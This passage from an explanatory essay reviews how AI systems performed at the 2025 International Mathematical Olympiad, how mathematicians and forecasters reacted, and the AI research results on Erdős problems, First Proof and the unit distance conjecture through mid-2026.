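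By July 2025, public models could find most of the necessary ideas if they had enough attempts. They lacked the ability to notice and fix their own mistakes within a single answer, but a fairly simple loop around the model could add that ability.

### Tao's list of changed conditions

The same model thus scored 13 points in one test and solved five problems in another, purely because of how people ran it. Terence Tao had made this point in general terms just after the contest. He asked readers to imagine a national team whose leader changes the rules in various ways. Most of his examples match something that happened with an AI system:

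| What the team leader changes | A similar case |
|---|---|
| Students get days for each problem | AlphaProof in 2024 |
| The leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient form | AlphaProof, Aristotle |
| Students may use computer algebra, proof checkers, textbooks or the internet | The systems that used Lean |
| All six students work on a problem together | Parallel reasoning at OpenAI and Google |
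| The leader suggests good approaches | Google's general advice, Huang and Yang's first hints |
| The leader hands in only the best of the six solutions | MathArena's selection from 32 |
| If nobody succeeds, the team withdraws and never mentions it | Unknown, since companies had no duty to publish failures |

Tao also gave a science-fiction version of the first change, in which the students still have four and a half hours but spend them in an expensive machine where months go by. This is a reasonable analogy for a company running many copies of a model at once, and it shows why keeping to the time limit is a poor measure of how much work went into an answer.

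Tao thought that students who might not reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones. He therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI systems, or between them and the contestants, unless someone other than the companies controlled the test. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. Marcus and Davis took this as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI, though Tao added a note that he had no single result in mind.

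Mowshowitz accepted the objections but thought they changed little. Even with nearly all of these advantages, he replied, 99.99% of high-school students would still almost always score zero. (He made exceptions for proof checkers, internet searches and hints that give away part of the solution.) He is surely right, so the systems could not have reached their scores without considerable mathematical ability, however favourable the conditions. But Tao was talking about students good enough for a national team. For them, the conditions can make the difference between no medal and gold, so we can't tell from a medal where a system ranks among them unless it worked under the same conditions.

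### Burnham's assessment and his forecast

Burnham concluded in August that the contest had revealed little about what AI could do. Five of the six problems were rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000, and only two other problems in that period had been as hard as problem 6. The results therefore showed only that the new models' ability was somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", a very wide range. In May, Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30. The contest also didn't settle whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof, which had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, because there was nothing of similar difficulty for them to try.

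Burnham did see an accomplishment in the models' reliability. Each system could submit only one answer per problem, and all five proofs were free of gaps. A model that solves each of five problems half the time, independently, will get all five right in only one exam out of 32. To get all five right in four exams out of five, it has to solve each problem about 96% of the time. Burnham found this reliability especially interesting because software can't verify a prose proof, although people have clear standards for what makes one valid. Models that learn to meet such standards might also become reliable in other fields where results are hard to check.

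Burnham's argument is convincing for problems 3, 4 and 5, which public models could already solve some of the time. It is weaker for problems 1 and 2. He relies on ratings of how hard problems are for people, but he had warned before the contest that people and machines find different problems hard. No public model had solved problem 1, which is rated 5, and they had scored almost nothing on problem 2. Huang and Yang's results suggest that more computation was enough to solve both, so perhaps no new kind of reasoning was involved. Still, the experimental models improved on the public ones by more than the MOHS ratings imply.

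His forecast from early July did less well than his advice to look beyond the medal:

| Forecast | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A system like AlphaProof reaches gold level, if Google releases a result | 70% | Google released none, but Harmonic's similar system proved five problems |
| A system like AlphaProof solves something creatively | 5% | Untested, since the five solved problems needed little creativity |
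| A language model solves three problems | 60% | Yes, and two more |
| A language model finds a creative solution, or solves problem 3 or 6 | 5% | Yes, because it solved problem 3 |

Only the two forecasts about language models clearly resolved. Measured in bits, as in Christiano's bet, Burnham did about a quarter of a bit better than a 50% forecast on the first and 3.3 bits worse on the second. The loss was partly bad luck with problem 3, which Burnham says more than 15% of contestants solved, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years.

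But an easy exam doesn't explain the whole miss. After OpenAI's announcement, Burnham wrote that language models had improved at proofs sooner than he had expected.

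## July and August 2025: what observers concluded from the gold-level scores

Few mathematicians had expected AI to get this good at Olympiad proofs so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), and some who had dismissed language models as too error-prone began to try them. The scores' implications for research were much less clear, since Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. In the weeks after the announcements, people made predictions about research mathematics and reasoning in general, a few with dates.

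### Hopes for research

Sheryl Hsu, one of the three researchers on OpenAI's team, wrote just after the announcement that she "wouldn't be surprised" if AI models found new theorems and contributed to original research by 2026. Her reason was that OpenAI's models had gone from 12% on the AIME to a gold-level score in about 15 months. Her wording is weak, since someone who gave the outcome a 30% chance could honestly use it. The contribution to research is the part of the prediction that matters, because finding new theorems is a low bar. AlphaGeometry's developers had already generated more than 100 million theorems by computer, and hardly anyone would want to read them.

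Her colleague Noam Brown wrote that AI was close to "substantially contributing to scientific discovery", but gave no date. He saw a big difference between an AI slightly below the best human performance and one slightly above it. Presumably he meant that scientists gain little from an AI slightly worse than the experts they can already ask.

Alexander Wei, who led the team, was more cautious. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked whether models would be solving Millennium Prize problems in a year, Wei said they were "still very far away". In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. In the same interview, Brown described a Stanford mathematician who sent him the same hard problem after every release of a reasoning model. The gold-level model couldn't solve it either, though it did recognise that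 it couldn't. Brown agreed that models were still bad at coming up with interesting questions, but he saw no fundamental barrier to their learning to do so.

Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University, thought mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI to crack unsolved problems at the frontier of their field, according to *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune. That is the reporter's paraphrase, and the story quotes Jung directly only as saying that solving hard problems in natural language "will enable the potential for collaboration between AI and mathematicians". He thought the same could happen in physics. Jung won IMO gold in 2003 and was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, so he knew the contest and one of the systems well, but he wasn't a neutral observer.

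Jung's reason is good. Mathematicians already state their conjectures in prose, so a model that works in prose avoids one of Kevin Buzzard's objections to AlphaProof, which was that Lean lacked the definitions needed to state the conjectures in his area.

The boldest of the well-known forecasts came from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who told the podcast Moonshots (2025) that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. He expected world-class AI programmers within one or two years. He gave the interview on 5 June 2025, six weeks before the gold-level scores, so they did not influence his forecast, and the year he allowed for mathematicians ended in June 2026. He argued that mathematics and programming are simpler for a computer than human speech because they use much smaller languages. He also called them "scale free", meaning that a system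 can keep practising using only more electricity, because it needs no sensors or data from the outside world.

AlphaProof illustrates the second reason, because it improved by practising against Lean. But that reason explains only why mathematics might come before, say, medicine, not why it should take a year. AlphaProof practised on an enormous scale and still did badly at combinatorics. Schmidt was also describing what he called the "San Francisco consensus", the view of people who work in AI there. When the hosts asked about the same group's dates for superintelligence, he guessed that the true wait would be one and a half to two times as long. The same correction would move the end of his one-year forecast for mathematicians to between December 2026 and June 2027. In December 2025, The Harvard Crimson (2025) quoted him as saying, "Many people believe that there will be AI mathematicians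 in the next year." This deadline was six months later than the original one, and he no longer said that the mathematicians would be world-class.

Some people in the Lean community expected even more. Asher (2025), in *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, thought it "not unlikely" that AI far beyond the best human mathematicians would arise within a year or two. Asher, who was developing AI tools for Lean, reasoned that such a model could essentially start doing research on its own once somebody connected it to a proof checker.

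### Doubts about research

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Andy Jiang suggested in the Lean chat that general access to such a model would already help researchers. Buzzard disagreed, in what is now his best-known remark on the gold-level scores. He wrote that when he arrived in Cambridge as an undergraduate "clutching my IMO gold medal", he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there.

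In the same post, Buzzard wrote that he had no opinion on whether machines would progress from high-school techniques to problems that require a deep understanding of modern research. He called it "a big open question", so his remark was not necessarily a prediction that AI wouldn't be useful.

Jiang accepted that new gold medalists can't do research, but asked people to imagine a mathematician who has one on call day and night and doesn't mind wasting the medalist's time. Researchers often wonder whether an idea works in some small example, and they can sometimes turn that into an Olympiad-level question. But Joseph Myers pointed out that researchers, unlike Olympiad contestants, often don't know exactly what they need to prove. A slightly different lemma (intermediate result) may do just as well, so they keep changing both the lemma and the larger argument until they have a lemma that they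 can prove and use.

In a statement reproduced by Willison, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said he was impressed by the gold. He then asked whether an AI proof of the still-open Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt listed several likely obstacles: long context (keeping a large amount of material in view at once), long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He added that some or all of them might be solved soon or might already have been, and he was fairly confident that most would be solved during his career.

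Litt was therefore describing what people could foresee in July 2025, and he didn't say how long a proof would take. He was right that the Olympiad results gave no reason to expect one.

In an August essay for Scientific American, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that she had tried discussing conjectures with chatbots as she would with a colleague. Their arguments tended to be correct on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". For example, every model she asked made the same mistake about idempotents, operations that have the same effect whether you apply them once or twice. Their arguments relied on idempotents behaving the same way in the weak infinite-dimensional categories she studies as in ordinary ones, which specialists know is false.

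Riehl said she would never trust a language model's proof that she couldn't verify herself, and she wanted AI proofs in a form that software can check. She compared getting a proof from a language model to getting a letter full of mathematics from a stranger, such as the one that Srinivasa Ramanujan, then unknown, sent G. H. Hardy in 1913. An expert had to study that letter carefully to recognize it as the work of a genius. With a formal proof, the recipient would only have to understand the statement of the theorem.

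In the Lean chat, Chris Birkbeck also said he wouldn't spend more than about ten minutes reading an AI proof written in prose. Jason Rute suggested that, to be useful in practice, models that write such proofs must either be right often enough that the proofs are worth reading or discard the wrong ones themselves.

Riehl had used models available to the public, so her experience is not direct evidence about the experimental ones, which had just written five proofs without a gap. But those proofs used mathematics that thousands of books and websites explain. Far fewer people have written about infinite-dimensional categories, and better reasoning doesn't help much if the model starts from a false assumption. Her objection is also more about trust than ability. A model that could write its research proofs in Lean would satisfy her, even if it made mistakes in conversation.

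Marcus and Ernest Davis were the harshest, calling Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". By their count, AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own. This was the Robbins conjecture, a question about the algebra of logic that a program settled in 1996. They didn't expect a tie for 27th place in a high-school contest to change that immediately.

One theorem in 29 years suggests a chance of about 3% a year if nothing has changed. But AI had never reached a gold-level score before July 2025 either, and the same calculation would have given that almost no chance, so a poor record is weak evidence about new methods. Marcus and Davis had a better case against the size of the jump Schmidt forecast, which would take AI from a single theorem of middling importance to the level of the world's best mathematicians in a year.

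### Claims about reasoning in general

OpenAI's researchers thought the method mattered more than the medal. Wei wrote in the announcement, which Willison reproduced in part, that they had used general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute rather than a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Brown added that the new techniques made language models much better at hard-to-verify tasks.

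In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei and Hsu explained why this could matter outside mathematics. Most things people want help with have no single correct answer. A report can be mostly right with a few errors, or accurate but badly written. Wei noted that some of the model's proofs were five to ten pages long and free of mistakes, while many of the best models of the time couldn't write a fully coherent five-page report. He expected this care and precision to help in many other fields. Hsu said people at OpenAI were already applying the methods beyond mathematics. The results would come in models after GPT-5, and Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research at the company, guessed that the first would arrive around the end of 2025.

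Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked Wei whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Wei did not claim that it does, but said the team had worked on ways to improve reinforcement learning, which he hoped would also improve models in other domains.

Marcus replied on social media that nobody had yet seen direct evidence of this generality. He wrote that OpenAI's model had scored only slightly higher than Google DeepMind's systems had a year earlier, and that people were assuming it was far more general. In their article, he and Davis argued that the companies hadn't explained why their systems did so well, so there was little reason to assume the techniques would work on any other kind of problem. They wanted to know whether the systems could also solve scientific problems, and whether the new training had made them worse at anything.

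The AI entrepreneur Yuchen Jin was not surprised by the gold. He thought AI could now beat people in mathematics and programming contests but was still "a long way" from being a competent intern who can work through a many-step project without messing it up. He thought models would need longer context and far fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), because one can ruin a long task. They would probably also need a new way of learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may get only a single number at the end of a long attempt, so it learns very little about which of its steps were good.

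Long projects are harder than they look because small chances of failure compound. If a project has 100 steps and a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each one, it finishes the project only 37% of the time. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.1%, it finishes 90% of the time.

This assumes that nobody notices and corrects mistakes. Human interns make plenty of mistakes, but they catch some themselves and their supervisors catch others. Huang and Yang's procedure had already let a public model find and fix errors in its own proofs. It was harder to say whether models could do the same in an office, because the standards for what counts as an error in a market analysis or a travel plan are less clear.

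### Arguing from a human medalist

Several of the strongest reactions were based on how rare gold-level scores are among people. Nat McAleese, an AI researcher, estimated that about 20 of the 17 million high-school students in the United States are at gold level, and called this "one-in-a-million math talent". The mathematician David White wrote that people who meet an IMO gold medalist immediately conclude that the medalist is much better at mathematics than they are, and that now "a bunch of robots can do it".

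The conclusion is reasonable for a person, but rarity alone doesn't justify it for a machine. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than all 17 million students, and nobody infers anything about its other abilities from that. In the Lean chat, Asher explicitly extended the conclusion to research, describing the Olympiad as a good test of "raw reasoning ability" and expecting research to follow from more general abilities. Asher was treating a contest score as a measure of general ability in machines, as it partly is in people, without measurements to show that it is.

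Brown's argument about performance slightly above the best humans has a similar weakness. It depends on how AI compares with human researchers, but the Olympiad compared it only with teenagers, 26 of whom scored higher. Hsu argued from a trend, Jung from the use of ordinary language and Schmidt from the ease of practising mathematics, so their arguments didn't depend on comparing AI with human medalists.

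Buzzard's reply also relies on a comparison with a person, himself at eighteen. He knew very little modern mathematics then and had never worked on one problem for years. A language model has read far more research than any professor. If he was no help in Cambridge mainly because he lacked knowledge, a model with his problem-solving ability and knowledge of the literature might be useful immediately, and his story supports the optimists. If he mainly lacked experience of long projects, the comparison holds, but it becomes the same argument as Litt's about task length.

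Asher had suggested that when people can't do something, they usually just haven't studied it. Buzzard replied that this isn't true of experts. A mathematician who can't solve a problem in their own field often knows all the relevant techniques and knows that they aren't strong enough. In that situation, a machine trained on everything humans know may be no better off than the expert, and could be worse off. Buzzard had seen "absolutely no evidence" of a machine making progress on such problems.

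This is convincing for famous problems that many experts have attacked for decades. It is less convincing for the thousands of open problems that only a few people have tried, such as the minor ones on the Erdős list that Will Sawin proposed as a test in 2024. An expert can also know everything in their own area and miss a useful technique from another. But Riehl's experience supports Buzzard's point that a model can be trained on the literature without understanding it. The models she tried had probably been trained on specialists' work in her subject, and they still got the basics wrong.

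### General training methods

The strongest argument for optimism is that a general method produced the score. If OpenAI could train a model to write good proofs without software to mark them, perhaps the same method could train models for research, or for anything else that people can judge but software can't. This would deal with "unclear rewards", one of the obstacles on Litt's list. The medal would then be evidence that the method works, regardless of what medals indicate about the teenagers who win them.

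Jiang pointed out a gap in the argument, since general techniques can produce a specialised system. For example, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by methods that work for many games, but the program could only play Go. OpenAI's model might similarly be good at Olympiad problems because its developers had tuned it to them, even if they could have tuned it to something else. Jiang suggested checking whether OpenAI's models started proving conjectures in the following months, as they should if the techniques were easy to apply to the latest research mathematics.

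Developers who want to apply the method elsewhere also need a way to tell good work from bad. Proofs are a favourable case because experts may take hours to check one but nearly always agree in the end. Wei himself said that it is easier to agree about a proof than about a poem. Some critics therefore denied that proofs are hard to verify at all. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "hard-to-verify", which can describe a proof that takes an expert an afternoon to check, a business plan that takes five years to succeed or fail, or a poem about which readers may never agree. Success with proofs makes success with reports more likely, but it is weak evidence that the method would work for business plans. The reliability that Burnham noted in his assessment for Epoch AI was also observed in a single field.

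There was some indirect evidence for generality in July 2025. A member of Google's team said that Deep Think had reached the same score without its special Olympiad material. Huang and Yang also obtained five solutions from the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. So a system didn't have to be an Olympiad specialist to reach gold level. But Huang and Yang's result also suggests that the new training methods were less essential than OpenAI's announcement implied.

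The 2025 scores are better evidence of wide ability than the 28 points of 2024, because AlphaProof could only write Lean proofs and AlphaGeometry 2 could only do geometry. But they don't show that a model that gets better at proofs also gets better at other work. To find out, someone would have to test the same model on both before and after the new training. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that in August 2025, because the company hadn't released the model.

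### Hours and years

The best argument on the doubtful side is that research takes so much longer than a contest problem. Riehl wrote that a frontier problem can take nine years instead of nine hours. Wei gave the most detailed version, partly in his announcement and partly in the Sequoia Capital interview:

| Task | Time a very good human needs |
|---|---|
| Grade-school word problem | About 6 seconds |
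| Problem from the MATH benchmark | About 1 minute |
| AIME question | About 10 minutes |
| IMO problem | About 100 minutes |
| Research breakthrough | About 1,500 hours |
| Millennium Prize problem | Tens or hundreds of thousands of hours |

A research breakthrough takes 900 times as long as an IMO problem, a gap Wei called "very intimidating". But the same figures can also be used to argue that models could close the gap soon. Wei recalled that grade-school problems were still a standard test for language models about two years earlier. If models had progressed from 6-second problems to 100-minute problems in that time, they had covered a factor of 1,000, or a factor of 10 every eight months.

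At that rate, models would solve problems that take people about 50 hours by July 2026, 1,500 hours by the summer of 2027, and 100,000 hours by the autumn of 2028. Hsu's prediction of new theorems by the next year fits this trend quite well, since a mathematician can prove a modest new theorem in 50 hours. Calling the Millennium problems "very far away", however, assumes that progress will slow down a lot.

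Progress might slow down. Brown noted that testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes about two months, so developers would have to wait that long to find out whether a change had helped. Training data is another difficulty, because published papers usually leave out the months of failed attempts behind the final argument. Some optimists instead expected each further factor of ten to be easier than the last. They reasoned that someone who can organise a year of work doesn't need a completely new skill to organise ten years of it.

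The extrapolation is very rough. It uses four kinds of contest or school problems to predict performance on something quite different, and "two years" is a round number from a conversation.

Unlike Buzzard's story, the argument doesn't treat a machine as if it were a medalist. Its deeper problem is that it measures difficulty on both sides of the comparison by how long people take, which is often misleading for machines. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a problem that only five contestants solved, while none of the public models that MathArena tested in July 2025 solved that year's easiest problem. Mathematicians also spend part of their 1,500 hours reading papers and doing long calculations, which a computer can do in minutes. If that work takes up most of the time, the true gap is much smaller than 900. If they spend most of it deciding what to prove, the gap could be larger, because the Olympiad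 doesn't test that ability.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that an Olympiad score is enough for research, which is how Litt used it. Wei also used it to judge that the Millennium problems were very far away, but it gives very little information about how long the remaining progress will take.

### What would count for or against each view

Many of these views can't be checked without a clearer standard. Buzzard and Marcus were mostly describing the evidence available in July 2025, so later results could settle their questions without showing that they were wrong to ask. A prediction can also come true even if the medal wasn't good evidence for it. Schmidt would have been right if world-class AI mathematicians had appeared by June 2026, but he made his forecast before anyone knew the scores.

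| Who | View | By when | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Models may derive new theorems and contribute to research | 2026 | AI supplies the main idea of results that specialists find worth publishing | Only trivial or already known theorems |
| Brown | AI is close to contributing substantially to science | No date | Important discoveries that depended on AI | AI only saves scientists time on routine work |
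| Jung, as Reuters reported it | Mathematicians will use AI to crack unsolved frontier problems | July 2026 | AI is essential to solving a problem that specialists had tried | AI solves only problems that nobody had seriously tried |
| Schmidt | World-class AI mathematicians will probably emerge | June 2026 | A series of AI results that would make a person one of the leading mathematicians | Isolated successes that depend on people for the method |
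| Asher | AI may go far beyond the best mathematicians | July 2027 | AI regularly solves problems in many fields that the best mathematicians can't | The best mathematicians are still ahead in important parts of research |
| Buzzard | It is an open question whether contest ability will lead to research ability | No date | High contest scores with little research for years | AI progress where experts had found the known techniques too weak |
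| Litt | A Riemann proof is not clearly on the horizon, and obstacles such as planning remain | No date | Models keep failing at work that takes people months | AI completes long research projects on its own |
| Riehl | AI proofs are subtly wrong at the cutting edge | No date | Specialists keep finding such errors in new models | AI regularly produces research proofs that pass a proof checker |
| Marcus and Davis | Schmidt's forecast is fantasy | June 2026 | AI has still proved almost no important theorems by itself | AI has proved several important theorems by itself |
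| Wei and Hsu | The new methods will help with hard-to-verify tasks in general | Models after GPT-5 | The same methods improve reports and other work that software can't mark | The gains stay within mathematics and programming |
| Marcus | There is no direct evidence that OpenAI's model is general | July 2025 | Outside tests find it weak beyond mathematics | Outside tests find similar gains in unrelated tasks |
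| Jin | A competent AI intern is a long way off | No date | Models keep ruining long projects with single mistakes | Models reliably finish projects of several days with ordinary supervision |

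## August 2025 to August 2026: first research results and a perfect Olympiad score

In October 2025, three months after the gold-level scores, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, so the result didn't confirm Sheryl Hsu's prediction about new theorems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom hadn't known about the papers, and his website lists a problem as open when he knows of no solution.

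Weil deleted the post, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called "embarrassing", according to Marcus. The two mathematicians who had done the searches, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, were more careful in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), claiming only that the model located published solutions. That was useful, since 685 of the 1,105 problems on the list counted as open at the end of October, and mathematicians had wasted time on some that were already solved. But finding a published proof is not evidence that the model could have devised it.

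The public version of Google's gold-level model also seemed better suited to assisting mathematicians than to producing new ideas. That month, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, found that the model was good at precise calculation and at using background knowledge, but showed limited creativity and sometimes got citations wrong.

### Small Erdős problems

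In November, AI systems began to contribute to new results. Three people and two AI systems settled only the second part of Problem 367, which concerns repeated prime factors in consecutive whole numbers, according to the Taiwanese magazine 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025). The main idea came from Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics. He saw how to disprove that part if a certain fact about remainders was true. Terence Tao gave that fact to Gemini Deep Think, which proved it in ten minutes. Tao then rewrote the proof so that people could follow it. Boris Alexeev, another mathematician, used Harmonic's Aristotle to translate the argument into Lean in two or three hours.

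A few days later, Harmonic announced that Aristotle, working alone, had solved Problem 124, which had been open for nearly 30 years. The problem starts with a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, and a list of all their powers, including a separate 1 for each number. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different entries in the list. When 1 is subtracted from each starting number, the reciprocals of the results must add up to at least 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 does for 3, 4 and 7.

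The list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Sums of the three 1s give every number up to 3. Adding the entry 3 extends this to 6, and adding the 4 extends it to 10. This continues forever as long as no entry is more than one above the total of the entries before it, and a short calculation shows that the condition on the reciprocals guarantees this.

A good Olympiad student could find this proof. It doesn't work for the harder version of the problem, which excludes the 1s that the process needs to start. Aristotle had solved an easier version, which arose because Erdős left out a condition in two of the three papers where he posed the problem. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread in the Lean community's chat, Kevin Buzzard first reacted by asking for someone to check the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy".

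Bloom was impressed that Aristotle needed no help, but he thought the proof was fairly easy and might have been in Aristotle's training data. Tao considered such problems among the easiest of the many that few people had looked at. He also thought that solving them showed AI had reached the threshold of original research.

That winter the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported a clearer case of an original idea. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, GPT-5 solved an open problem in algebraic geometry with techniques from a different part of the subject instead of the usual ones. Schmitt's paper labels every paragraph as written by a person or by AI and links to the prompts. Unlike Weil, Schmitt knew the field and could judge whether the idea was new.

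Two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, then tried batches of Erdős problems on public models. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that they announced a solution to Problem 333 early on Christmas morning and learned within hours that Erdős had published one in 1977. By 4 January 2026, they had a proof of Problem 728, a question about when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the proof, and Aristotle checked it in Lean. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew a problem's answer, so they made the problems sound easier than they were.

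*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes Problem 728 as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution known. Tao called the result a milestone but added that the AI had received some feedback after a first attempt, and that similar results with similar proofs already existed. GPT-5.2 Pro also solved Problem 397 in January 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that China had already used that problem in 2012 to select its IMO team.

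In a larger search by Google DeepMind, described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026), Tony Feng and 23 co-authors, including Junehyuk Jung, used Gemini to attempt 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. They obtained four new solutions and found nine old ones. The Decoder reports that only 6.5% of the AI's answers were useful. That figure seems to cover only the answers worth assessing, since 13 is 6.5% of 200. The 13 solutions cover less than 2% of all 700 problems.

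### First Proof

It is hard to rule out that a model has seen the solution to a problem that has been public for decades. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to avoid this with *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own research. They had already solved the questions, but the answers had never appeared online or in a talk. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger works, with proofs of about five pages or less. The mathematicians encrypted the answers and gave everyone about a week to try the questions.

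The ten questions tested only the last stage of research, when somebody has already chosen the question and developed the concepts needed to state it. When the people who set them gave the best public models one attempt at each, the models struggled with many.

The companies' internal systems did better. Google's research system Aletheia solved six problems, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). OpenAI's model, which was still in training, solved two at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdraws another proof the company had thought was correct. It also explains that staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked the model to expand proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. These are among the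 changed conditions that Tao had warned about in July 2025. The organisers didn't verify the results. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran all the systems themselves.

| | First batch, February 2026 | Second batch, June 2026 |
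|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any, including companies' internal models | Four, all using public models |
| Who ran them | The participants | The organisers |
| Human help | Possible | Almost certainly none |
| Marking | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees per solution, who didn't know which system wrote it |
| Problems solved | Six by Aletheia, at least five by OpenAI's model | Seven by at least one system |

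Four systems together solved the seven problems, and a proof counted as a solution if it needed at most minor revisions. But the organisers had kept only problems that several public models failed to solve in 30 minutes, so the test was harder than a random sample of lemmas. Spending more also improved results. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone on all ten problems cost $117. A system built around the same model by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University cost $3,186 to run on nine problems, and it did at least as well on each as the model alone.

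One system solved a problem about random processes by a new route that impressed the referees. Three of the four systems, including that one, solved a geometry problem by adapting the problem-setter's earlier paper, in places line by line, without proper credit. The referees often found that the AI proofs explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. On a problem set by Larry Guth, one system relied on a theorem that was essentially what it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. Emily Riehl's complaint that AI arguments are subtly wrong at the cutting edge therefore still applied to many proofs by public models in June 2026.

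### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, shortly before the second First Proof test, OpenAI announced a much more important result, on a question Erdős asked in 1946 that became one of the best-known problems in combinatorial geometry. If n dots are placed on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of dots one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most dots have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair uses two dots.

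A finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. If the spacing is 1/5, a dot is exactly one unit from the dot five steps across and, by Pythagoras's theorem, from the dot three steps across and four steps up. Counting all directions, a dot far from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1, giving about 6n pairs. With other spacings, the number of neighbours can grow without limit as the grid gets larger, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

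OpenAI's model proved that some arrangements can. For some fixed δ greater than 0 and infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. The conjecture is false, but the best possible growth rate is still unknown and lies between n^1.014 and n^(4/3), an upper limit from 1984.

The dots of Erdős's grid can represent numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Sawin explains why the obvious way to improve the grid, using a richer number system, looks hopeless. If you choose any one system and take more and more of its numbers, you get exactly Erdős's growth rate again.

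The model instead used an endless sequence of number systems with more and more dimensions, and took from each the numbers in a region of fixed size. With each added dimension, the number of neighbours at distance 1 grows by at least a fixed factor, while the number of dots grows by at most another fixed factor. The number of neighbours is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of dots, which Erdős thought impossible. The proof keeps only two of the coordinates to get a flat picture. The hard part is showing that suitable number systems exist, for which the model used theory well known to number theorists but not to most people who work on dots in the plane.

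According to OpenAI (2026), the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. The company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to improve the presentation. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and found a simpler version.

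Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt, who had doubted in 2025 that Olympiad scores were much of a guide to research ability, called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample without finding one. He had also thought of the model's approach, but found it "very scary" because it often fails and takes so much time to explore.

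Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he thought needed less insight. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise the grid, and try number systems with more and more dimensions. He guessed that the whole list would be fairly short, so AI might have an advantage only in certain kinds of problem, though he didn't expect progress to stop there.

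Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the nine mathematicians who commented on the proof could have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, since nearly everyone believed the conjecture. The experts on this problem mostly didn't know the relevant techniques, so the result shows that AI can find a missed connection between fields. It doesn't resolve Buzzard's doubt about problems that defeat experts who know all the relevant techniques, because it doesn't show that AI can make progress where every known technique is too weak.

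### The 2026 Olympiad

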